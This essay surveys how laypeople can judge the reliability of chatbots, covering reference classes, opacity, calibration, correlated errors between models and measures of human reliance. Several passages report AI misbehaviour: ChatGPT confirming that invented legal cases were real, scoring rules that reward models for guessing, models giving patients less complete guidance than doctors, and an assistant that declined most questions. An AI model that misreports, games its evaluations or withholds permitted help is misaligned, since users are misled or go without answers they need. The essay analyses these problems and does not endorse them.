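Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 98% of questions on capital cities and 70% of questions on case law. (These figures are made up.) A tenant asks it whether any court has ruled a clause in her lease unenforceable, and it names a case. How likely is the answer to be right?

The tenant should use the chatbot's 70% success rate on questions like hers, because the overall rate depends on the mix of test questions. If nine in ten test questions are about capitals, the chatbot scores 95.2% overall. If only one in ten is, it scores 72.8%. The company could raise the overall score by adding geography questions, without making the chatbot's answers to the tenant any more reliable.

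But it's not clear why she should stop there. Her question is also about housing law, in one country, and perhaps about a recent decision of a minor court. The chatbot's success rate may be different for each of these classes. If she keeps narrowing the class, it will eventually contain only her own question, and the success rate will be either 0% or 100%, but she won't know which. This is the *reference-class problem*. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a version of it, known in epistemology as the generality problem, against Goldman's theory. Durán and Formanek hold that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, but it is hard to decide which situations count as similar.

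A chatbot's overall accuracy can overstate its reliability on a particular question, even one as simple as a country's capital. There are about 195 countries, so a chatbot that gets 98% of their capitals right makes about four mistakes. Those mistakes might all concern countries like Bolivia, whose constitutional capital is Sucre although the government sits in La Paz. If there are a dozen countries with similarly confusing capitals and all four mistakes are among them, the chatbot is right about only two thirds of that group, so someone who asks about Bolivia shouldn't be 98% confident in the answer.

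Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. This is sensible, but a narrower class usually contains fewer cases. If a chatbot gets 700 out of 1,000 case-law questions right, its true rate on such questions is probably between 67% and 73%. If it gets 14 out of 20 right on housing cases from one court, the rate is again 70%, but the plausible range is about 48% to 85%. For a housing case from that court, the second figure is more relevant but much less precise, and no general rule determines which to prefer.

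I think the problem is less serious for a user than for a theory of justification, because a user can use only the differences she can recognise before she knows the answer. The tenant can tell that she is asking about case law, but she probably can't tell that the training data contained very little about this particular court. A housing lawyer might guess that. The lawyer and the tenant could then be justified to different degrees in believing the same answer.

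Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, reach a similar conclusion using the example of a rescue robot that labels what its camera detects. When its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses will be more careful. They argue that the process that has to be reliable includes the user's reasoning as well as the software. They also object that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how reliable a process must be. Producing more true beliefs than false ones is the bare minimum, and they think the required rate should rise with the moral stakes. For example, a 70% success rate may be enough for finding a case to read, but it is too low for a court filing.

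The invented 70% is close to some real results. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of three commercial legal research tools. The versions they tested gave fabricated or unsupported responses to between 17% and 33% of questions. Some cited a real case that didn't support the claim, which is harder to catch than a case that doesn't exist.

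Goldman's espresso drinker can expect a good cup tomorrow only if the same machine remains available to him. A chatbot's track record likewise belongs to one version of the whole system, which the operator may since have replaced. The old record is still some evidence about the new version, which usually comes from the same developers and has probably been tested in similar ways. But it now supports a weaker inference, about what this company tends to release. Even a better average wouldn't reassure the tenant much, because the new version could improve at mathematics and get worse at housing law.

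### Koskinen and the missing responsible person

Scientists relied on instruments they didn't understand long before AI. A biologist may have no idea how her microscope's software sharpens an image, but she can trust the engineers who do. Koskinen thinks that AI has removed such people from the chain. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them, and they can trust only agents who can take responsibility for their work.
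2. A scientist may rely on an instrument that she doesn't understand only if she can trust someone who does.
3. Nobody fully understands how many AI systems reach their results, including the people who built them.
4. So when scientists rely on such a system, there is nobody they can trust in the way that science requires.

The third premise draws on Paul Humphreys, who called a process *essentially opaque* to people if their own limitations would prevent them from knowing everything in it that matters to the result, even with more training. Koskinen's example is a small, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked so well. A scientist will notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may not notice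 if it confuses two kinds of gull.

Koskinen also worries about value judgements. Someone who designs a tumour test has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a tumour, and other scientists have to trust that this decision was reasonable. When training a classifier has in effect set this trade-off, there may be nobody who made the decision and can answer for it.

Computational reliabilists would reply that scientists can test the classifier. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but says it leaves out responsibility. I find her second premise too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they weren't irresponsible, because they could trust people who had observed its effects. Similarly, the people who test a classifier can take responsibility for the tests and measure how many tumours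 it misses and how many false alarms it raises, even if they can't explain any single result.

Others, including John Zerilli and colleagues, point out that human minds are opaque too, and argue that it is unfair to demand more of machines. They had in mind officials and other decision-makers, and Koskinen answers that science is different. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she then has to give reasons that her colleagues can inspect, and these reasons don't depend on how her brain produced the idea. With an opaque classifier, there may be no separate reasons to inspect. This is Koskinen's best point, but it also limits the problem, and she accepts Eamon Duede's argument that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI only to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means.

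A more surprising reply is that the scientist and the AI system together form a single "extended" agent, and that the human takes responsibility for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the human could respond when something goes wrong, which a scientist often couldn't do with an opaque system. Andy Clark drops the requirement, since people don't monitor their own memories either. But he and David Chalmers also held that a tool becomes part of someone's mind only if that person accepts its output more or less automatically, and Koskinen observes that careful scientists don't treat AI this way. If the scientist remains the only agent, the system becomes what Koskinen calls a *quasi-agent*. Scientists depend on it much as they depend on a colleague, but it can't answer for its mistakes.

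Koskinen shows that nobody may be able to vouch for how an opaque system reached a particular result. People can still vouch for how often the system is right about results of that kind, but they again have to decide which results count as the same kind. Her argument is therefore most worrying when the tests didn't cover similar cases and nobody can confirm the result independently. The woman with the verapamil is in a better position because a pharmacist can look up the interaction.

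### What a responsible inquirer owes

Some of a chatbot's workings are hidden only because its operator keeps them secret, and this secrecy affects ordinary users more than developers. In 2013 Boaz Miller and Isaac Record discussed the same problem with search engines, which filter and rank pages by methods the companies don't disclose. Someone who reads the first page of results can't tell what the search engine has left out.

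Miller and Record argued that whether a belief is justified depends partly on whether the person has inquired responsibly. A responsible inquirer tries, as far as she can, to find out whether her information is biased or incomplete. How she does this depends on her circumstances and the technology available to her. If she uses a search engine, she may have to consult a library or another search engine as well, but she doesn't have to work out the search engine's secret formula. Her belief is less justified if she relies only on filtered results than if she knows how the filter works or also uses other sources.

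A chatbot user can't read the chatbot's hidden instructions, but she can read the documentation that comes with it. Checking its answers with a second chatbot is less useful than it seems if the second one searches the same web pages or learned from similar text, because it may make the same mistake.

This account makes reasonable demands of people, but it can't replace an account of reliability. If the woman is ill on a remote island with no pharmacist and no leaflet, asking the chatbot is all she can do, and nobody should criticise her for it, but that doesn't make the chatbot any more likely to be right. Somebody who never checks anything may still end up with mostly true beliefs because the system they use is excellent. When a belief is formed responsibly but not reliably, or the reverse, it seems better to describe both facts than to argue over whether the belief is "justified".

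### Two proposals from 2026

Two groups of researchers have recently tried to specify what properties an AI system needs for people to be justified in relying on it. Neither group assumes that AI systems have beliefs.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, is mainly about future systems that will gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. It proposes three properties such systems should have, the first of which is *demonstrable competence*. Marchal, Chan and colleagues want developers to show that a system meets an agreed standard in each field before people use it widely there, so that, at the least, a legal assistant is not advertised on its answers to geography questions. They also want tests of whether a system keeps its knowledge consistent as the world changes. For instance,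 a system that learns of a new pope should also update what it reports about the Church's views.

The second property is *falsifiability*. The system should present its claims so that others can prove them wrong, by listing its evidence and stating when its conclusion would no longer hold. For example, it might specify that a painkiller dose is safe only for someone with healthy kidneys, and the user may know whether hers are. The third is *epistemically virtuous behaviour*: the system avoids false statements, is honest about the limits of its knowledge and revises its claims when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues concede that current systems fall short. The reasoning a model displays may be plausible without reflecting how it reached the answer, and models are often overconfident and wrong about what they know.

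Karnatak and colleagues, at Oxford, ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer, check it, dispute it or leave it alone, instead of assessing the system as a whole. They set three conditions and hold that a system can't make up for failing one by doing well on the others.

*Epistemic humility* requires the system to indicate when an answer is uncertain and what the user should do about it, and to keep the warning when the user asks again. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. But a system can also warn or decline to answer too often. AVA-AI, an assistant for development researchers that Karnatak worked on, at first had only about 50 reports to draw on and declined to answer 40 to 70% of the time.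 Users concluded that it wasn't very capable. Once it had over 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

*Epistemic access* requires that the user can examine and challenge the basis of an answer. A citation alone isn't enough, as the legal research tools showed. She must be able to tell whether the source supports the claim, why the system chose it, and how to get a mistake corrected.

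*Resistance to epistemic injustice* requires that the system not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In one comparison, IatroBench gave five models 22 medical scenarios, each presented once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. The clinical facts were the same, but the models gave more complete guidance to the supposed doctor. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional. The scenarios described people for whom the usual referrals had failed or were unavailable, and a patient who relies on such a refusal may think that no useful answer exists.

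This last condition is a good one for designers, but I doubt that every justified belief requires it. If a chatbot gives the woman a correct answer about verapamil and links to a passage that plainly supports it, she has good grounds to believe the answer even if the chatbot treats someone else's question unfairly. Unfairness that affects her own answer usually makes it less accurate or less complete, which is a reliability problem. Karnatak and colleagues assume that the system is accurate before their three conditions apply. Focusing on a single answer therefore doesn't avoid the reference-class problem, because somebody still has to decide which accuracy figure is relevant to that answer.

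A user can verify parts of both proposals, but not all of either.

| Condition | What a user can check | What she can't easily check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence (Marchal and colleagues) | Answers to a few questions she already knows | The success rate on questions like hers, in the current version |
| Falsifiability (Marchal and colleagues) | Whether the stated evidence exists and the stated conditions apply to her | Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer |
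| Virtuous behaviour (Marchal and colleagues) | Whether the system corrects itself when she supplies good evidence | Whether it is honest when she has no evidence to supply |
| Humility (Karnatak and colleagues) | Whether a warning appears, and survives a second question | Whether warnings appear mostly on wrong answers |
| Access (Karnatak and colleagues) | Whether a cited passage supports the claim, if she can understand it | Which sources the search tool passed over |
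| Resistance to injustice (Karnatak and colleagues) | Whether the answer changes when she claims to be a doctor | Whether that change is more than chance variation |

Most of what a user can check concerns a single answer. To find out whether a system's warnings coincide with its mistakes, or whether it gives patients worse answers than it gives doctors, someone has to ask the same version many questions and know the correct answers. She can't do this for every subject she might want advice on. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users therefore have to rely mainly on certification by people who can test the system properly. A user would then need a reason to believe the certifiers, since she can't repeat their tests, just as Hardwig's physicists couldn't repeat one another's work.

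## How can a layperson judge a source they cannot check?

A patient can't repeat a drug trial, and a juror can't redo the fingerprint analysis. Both have to decide whom to believe, usually by judging the source.

### The filter people already have

Humans depend on what others tell them, so they need some protection against error and deceit. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this. People check whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether the message fits with what they already believe. If a neighbour says that the bridge into town has collapsed, a listener may ask whether the neighbour has been near the bridge, whether he enjoys teasing people, and whether the news fits with the fact that a bus crossed ten minutes ago.

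Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty is a bigger danger than honest mistakes. Other people make mistakes about as often as we do, and they know things we don't, so we would usually benefit from believing them if mistakes were the only risk. But their interests differ from ours, and sometimes they gain by misleading us. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also keep some attention on where they are going, mostly without noticing. On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust but is the opposite of blind trust.

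Psychologists disagree about how good this filter is. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then told them whether each was true. When distracted at that moment, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, with effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also point out that if people become critical only when circumstances call for it, some mental process must already be monitoring for those circumstances.

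That is a good reply to Gilbert, but it shows only that people can withhold belief, not that they withhold it from the right claims. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Perhaps we mostly hear the truth because people mostly tell it, and our vigilance adds little. The experiments remove much of what people normally use to judge honesty, such as knowing the speaker and hearing from others later. Even so, vigilance can also fail badly outside the laboratory. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses a movement whose members seemed to have abandoned their ordinary vigilance and become reckless. The movement did not welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend its officially public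 meetings.

A layperson has fewer cues for judging a chatbot than for judging a person. The woman who asks about verapamil and Paxlovid can compare the answer with what she already believes, but she is asking because she knows little about the subject. A chatbot doesn't blush or avoid eye contact, and it has no local reputation to lose. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper that adopts Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude, recommends that users be ready to suspend this attitude when they see signs of malfunction, without actively looking for them. This is sensible advice for errors that have visible signs, such as a reference that doesn't exist, but a wrong answer about two drugs may have no visible signs.

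### Argument and polish

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. This is the same Goldman whose theory of reliable processes appeared in the discussion of justification. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by third parties, including degrees and licences;
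4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

An argument can convince a novice directly if she can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. Usually she can't, because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But she may still learn something from watching experts debate. If one can answer every objection and the other can't answer any, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they answer, because a well-coached witness can do both. He cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people are paid well for a convincing manner.

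A chatbot has this polish too, and can argue as smoothly for taking the two pills together as against it. Its reasons may also have little to do with its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time on average, but only about 9% of the clinical concepts cited by either model appeared in both explanations. This doesn't prove that the explanations were made up after the fact, since two doctors can reach the same diagnosis by different routes, but it does make them poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

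A layperson can still verify parts of an argument, such as whether a quoted sentence really is in the cited leaflet. She can also see how an answer holds up against objections. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Unanimously Wrong*, using small language models and medical exam questions. They asked each question eight times, and when all eight answers agreed, they searched for documents that supported a different answer and asked again. The models changed a wrong unanimous answer in 14.0 to 26.5% of cases, and a correct one in only 3.3 to 5.5%.

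Their main model's answers agreed at once on 746 questions from one exam, and 100 of those answers were wrong. Suppose the challenge changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, roughly the middle of each range. Then 46 answers change, 20 of which were wrong, and 700 stay the same, 80 of which are wrong. So if an answer changes, the original had about a 43% chance of being wrong, which is a serious warning, but an answer that stays the same still has an 11.4% chance of being wrong, hardly better than the 13.4% before the challenge.

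### When a chatbot states how sure it is

Some chatbots will give a percentage if asked how confident they are. This number is useful only if it tracks accuracy. A source's confidence is *calibrated* if, among all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and likewise for every other level. (Calibrated reliance, by contrast, is something the user achieves.)

Researchers often measure this with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

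A low calibration error isn't enough, though. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but the woman can't use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt. She could if it were more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Recent measurements of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy are discouraging. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1-mini for its confidence on 50 graduate-level science questions and got a usable number on 39. The expected calibration error was 32 points. Confidence was only weakly related to correctness, and the sample was too small to rule out no relationship. Asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true gave an error of 39 points. This was a small test of a 2025 model on hard questions, so it doesn't establish the error for the chatbot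 a layperson might use. But Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that leading models almost never declined to answer when they should have, and that training them to reason made this worse.

Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models give false answers partly because of the first stage of their training and partly because of how developers test them afterwards. If a fact appears only once in the training text, as an obscure person's birthday might, the model has no pattern from which to work it out, so a model that answers such questions will get some of them wrong. Most well-known tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero. A developer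 who wants a high score therefore has a reason to produce a model that always guesses.

When OpenAI, where Kalai worked, announced the paper, it compared two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

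Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold and penalise mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" earns zero. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then loses 2.2 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The incentive to guess that they describe is real, but their argument doesn't show how much of the present overconfidence comes from it. The new scoring would also help only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right.

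### Do two systems that agree know more than one?

The woman might ask a second chatbot. Suppose each chatbot is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions about drug interactions, and she asks both the same 1,000 questions. She learns less from their agreement if they make the same mistakes.

| When the second chatbot errs | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
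| Independently of the first | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| In half the cases where the first errs | 850 | 50 | 100 | 94.4% |
| Exactly where the first errs | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

If two chatbots make errors independently, their agreement cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2%. If each errs in half the cases where the other does, the chance is still 5.6%.

Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from him. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. In the independent case, the second chatbot agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement is nine times as likely if the answer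 is correct, so it raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, a probability of 98.8%. In the middle row, the second chatbot agrees 94.4% of the time when the first is right and 50% when it is wrong, so the odds rise only to 17:1. In the bottom row it always agrees, so the odds don't change.

Real systems seem to be close to the middle row. The correlation between two systems' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the middle row it is 0.44. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.68 between repeated answers from a single model. If those figures held for two 90%-accurate chatbots on yes-or-no questions, their agreed answers would be right 94.2%, 93.8% and 92.4% of the time, respectively. On this calculation, it makes little difference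 whether the second chatbot comes from a rival company or from the same family as the first.

Agreement between chatbots is weakest as evidence on yes-or-no questions, because two chatbots that are both wrong must give the same answer. When there are many possible answers, wrong ones can differ. Liu gave mathematics problems to four models, and on the 85% of problems where all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. That was still far better than the panel's overall accuracy of 37%, which is surprisingly low for such strong models and may reflect how Liu ran the test. Liu found that when all four models made the same mistake on a science question, they had typically applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

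Different AI models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If the pattern continues, better chatbots will make fewer mistakes but will share a larger proportion of them.

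A user can't easily tell whether two models are independent by reading their answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in meaning shared practically as much error on tests as the most similar pairs. A measure based on file compression, which picks up shared patterns in how the text is put together, was more successful. Pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much shared error, beyond what chance would produce, as the most similar pairs. This could help engineers who combine several models, but it doesn't help a user comparing two models' answers in a browser.

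Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. On 77% of the questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The small model that Wang and colleagues tested did better on ordinary medical exam questions, but on expert-level questions 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

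Disagreement is more useful, because if two chatbots give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, however much their errors overlap. In the table's middle row, the 100 questions on which they disagree include half of each chatbot's mistakes. The woman should call a pharmacist if the chatbots disagree, but their agreement isn't enough reason to skip the call.

### Appraisals, interests and track records

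Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a kind of agreement, because examiners certify people who use methods and hold beliefs that the examiners accept. Credentials therefore raise the problem of independence again, and it is acute when one model grades another, as often happens in AI testing. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself.

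An exam written for people is harder to interpret when a model passes it. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has almost certainly also learned to ask what else the patient is taking, and examiners can leave much of this kind of skill untested because people tend to learn it along with the tested material. A model can answer pharmacology questions correctly and still overlook missing information, as several did in the painkiller test described earlier. An appraisal is therefore most useful when people who already knew the right answers tested the system on the task in question.

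Comparing interests helps a novice choose between two sources when only one has a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Rival AI companies have similar commercial interests, so comparing them this way seldom gives a reason to prefer one chatbot over another. The comparison is more useful between a chatbot and a pharmacist or a public health service. Interests also matter more when the question is about an AI company's own privacy policy than when it is about verapamil, because the company has more to gain from a particular answer. Goldman warns that a whole field can also share a bias, which is much harder for a novice to detect.

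Goldman thinks that a track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can use it even if she couldn't have worked out the right answers herself, because a claim can be hard for her to judge at one time and easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who knows nothing about engines can also tell whether the car starts after the mechanic's repair.

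Checking a source's track record carries over to AI better than the other four methods, and in one respect it works better for AI than for people. Goldman's juror can't test an expert witness, but anyone can ask a chatbot questions whose answers are in a reference book. A small test can still miss a substantial error rate. Suppose the woman compares forty answers about drug interactions with the printed leaflets and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 7.2%, she would still have a 5% chance of seeing a perfect result. To rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row. The answers she checks also have to resemble the one she needs and come from the same version of the chatbot.

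Everyday experience with a chatbot is weaker evidence of its reliability than a deliberate test. A person soon finds out if the code it writes doesn't run. But if it tells her that two drugs are safe together, and she takes them and feels fine, she learns little about whether it was right, because a dangerous combination doesn't harm everyone who takes it. So people get the most feedback on questions where mistakes are easy to see, and may carry the confidence they gain over to questions where mistakes are hard to see.

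### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers have a quick way to collect several of Goldman's kinds of evidence. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described it in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where a professional-looking logo or a respectable domain name often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew called *lateral reading*. They reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

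Pupils can be taught to judge online sources better. In a 2022 trial, Wineburg and colleagues had teachers in an urban school district give six 50-minute lessons on how to do this in ordinary government classes. The 271 pupils who took the lessons improved significantly more than 228 pupils in comparison classes. The researchers matched the two groups but didn't assign pupils at random, so some of the difference may have come from the schools or teachers. The trial also doesn't show how many pupils kept using what they had learned when nobody was testing them.

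Searching can also do harm. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which encouraging people to search online while evaluating news articles made them more likely to believe the false ones. The effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. The experiments didn't quite test lateral reading, in which readers first ask who is behind a source and don't accept a story just because other pages repeat it. But they do show that the value of searching depends on the quality of the results.

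Machine-written pages make this problem worse. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of recent US news articles, and note that people now use language models to create whole encyclopedias. The school trial took place before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show whether the lessons work under these conditions. Goldman's rule suggests they would fail when the pages a reader compares share a source. If six health websites used the same model to write their pages on Paxlovid, all six may contain its mistake about verapamil, and reading the sixth is like questioning another of the guru's followers. A chatbot that searches the web may then cite these pages to support its answer.

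Machine-written text can still have value as a second source. Goldman allows that someone who learned a claim from another person can add evidence for it, if they looked for reasons to reject it and would have dropped it had they found any. A pharmacist who checked a model's draft against the prescribing information meets this condition, but a writer who copied from a chatbot does not. So the woman should ask whether anyone who worked on each page would have noticed if the chatbot was wrong. For the leaflet in the Paxlovid box, the answer is probably yes, because its text is based on the manufacturer's studies and a regulator's review.

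## What is calibrated reliance, and how is it measured?

After judging a source as well as she can, a person still has to decide when to act on what it tells her. Decades before chatbots, psychologists studied this decision in people who used autopilots and factory controllers. Their field, *human factors*, is the study of how people work with machines.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three mistakes people make with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. *Abuse* is designers and managers automating a task without considering how this will affect the people who work with the machine. Abuse can encourage misuse and disuse.

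False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often happen because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a drug-checking program flags 95% of dangerous drug pairs and only 5% of safe ones. If one pair in 100 is dangerous, out of 10,000 pairs it will flag 95 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones. About five in six of its alerts are false, so doctors may start to ignore them all.

Both kinds of failure have done damage outside the laboratory. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

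Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. *Overtrust* exceeds the machine's capabilities and can lead to misuse, while *distrust* falls short of them and can lead to disuse.

A person's confidence in an AI system can match its accuracy on average but not on particular kinds of question. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about common and rare drug pairs equally often, and it is right about 95% of the common pairs and 60% of the rare ones. If she is 80% confident in its answers about common pairs and 75% confident about rare ones, her average confidence is 77.5%, exactly the chatbot's average accuracy. But her confidence is only 5 points lower for rare pairs, while the chatbot's accuracy is 35 points lower, a mismatch that Lee and See call poor *resolution*.

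They also ask how specific someone's trust is. With high *functional specificity*, she trusts each part or mode of a system on its own merits, so she might accept a chatbot's summary of a leaflet but not its arithmetic. With high *temporal specificity*, her trust rises and falls as the system's abilities change. Adjusting trust this way is difficult with a chatbot, because the operator can replace the model without telling her. A ship's officer could at least have checked the *Royal Majesty*'s position against another instrument.

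### Why asking people is not enough

The easiest way to find out how much people trust a system is to ask them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, researchers asked participants for ratings, such as how much they trusted the system or how useful they found it, and also measured how participants behaved.

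People's ratings of their own reliance predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it for ordinary reasons. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but don't have time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also correct their opinion of a system without changing how they use it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke on a computer program that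 gave expert advice. Information about the program helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly wouldn't measure whether that behaviour was appropriate. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two users both say they trust it 80% and accept 80 of its answers. One user accepts only the 80 correct answers, while the other accepts 60 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones.

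Raees and Papangelis add that someone may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with her. Trust ratings can still show why people avoid a system or what they believe about it. But to find out whether people rely on it appropriately, researchers have to compare people's decisions with what was true in each case.

### Eight possible cases

Researchers also need to know what a person would have decided without the advice. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered a question alone, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Psychologists call this a *judge-advisor system*, with the person as the judge. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of labelling these cases, which they call the traditional, appropriateness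 and dominance views.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
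| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

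Suppose the woman with the verapamil first thinks that she can take the two drugs together, the chatbot correctly warns her that they interact, and she changes her mind. On the traditional view this is appropriate reliance, on the appropriateness view it is correct AI reliance, and on the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance". In the dominance labels, the adjective describes whether the final answer was right and the noun describes what the person did. "Over-reliance" here means giving up her own answer for the AI's, even if the AI was right.

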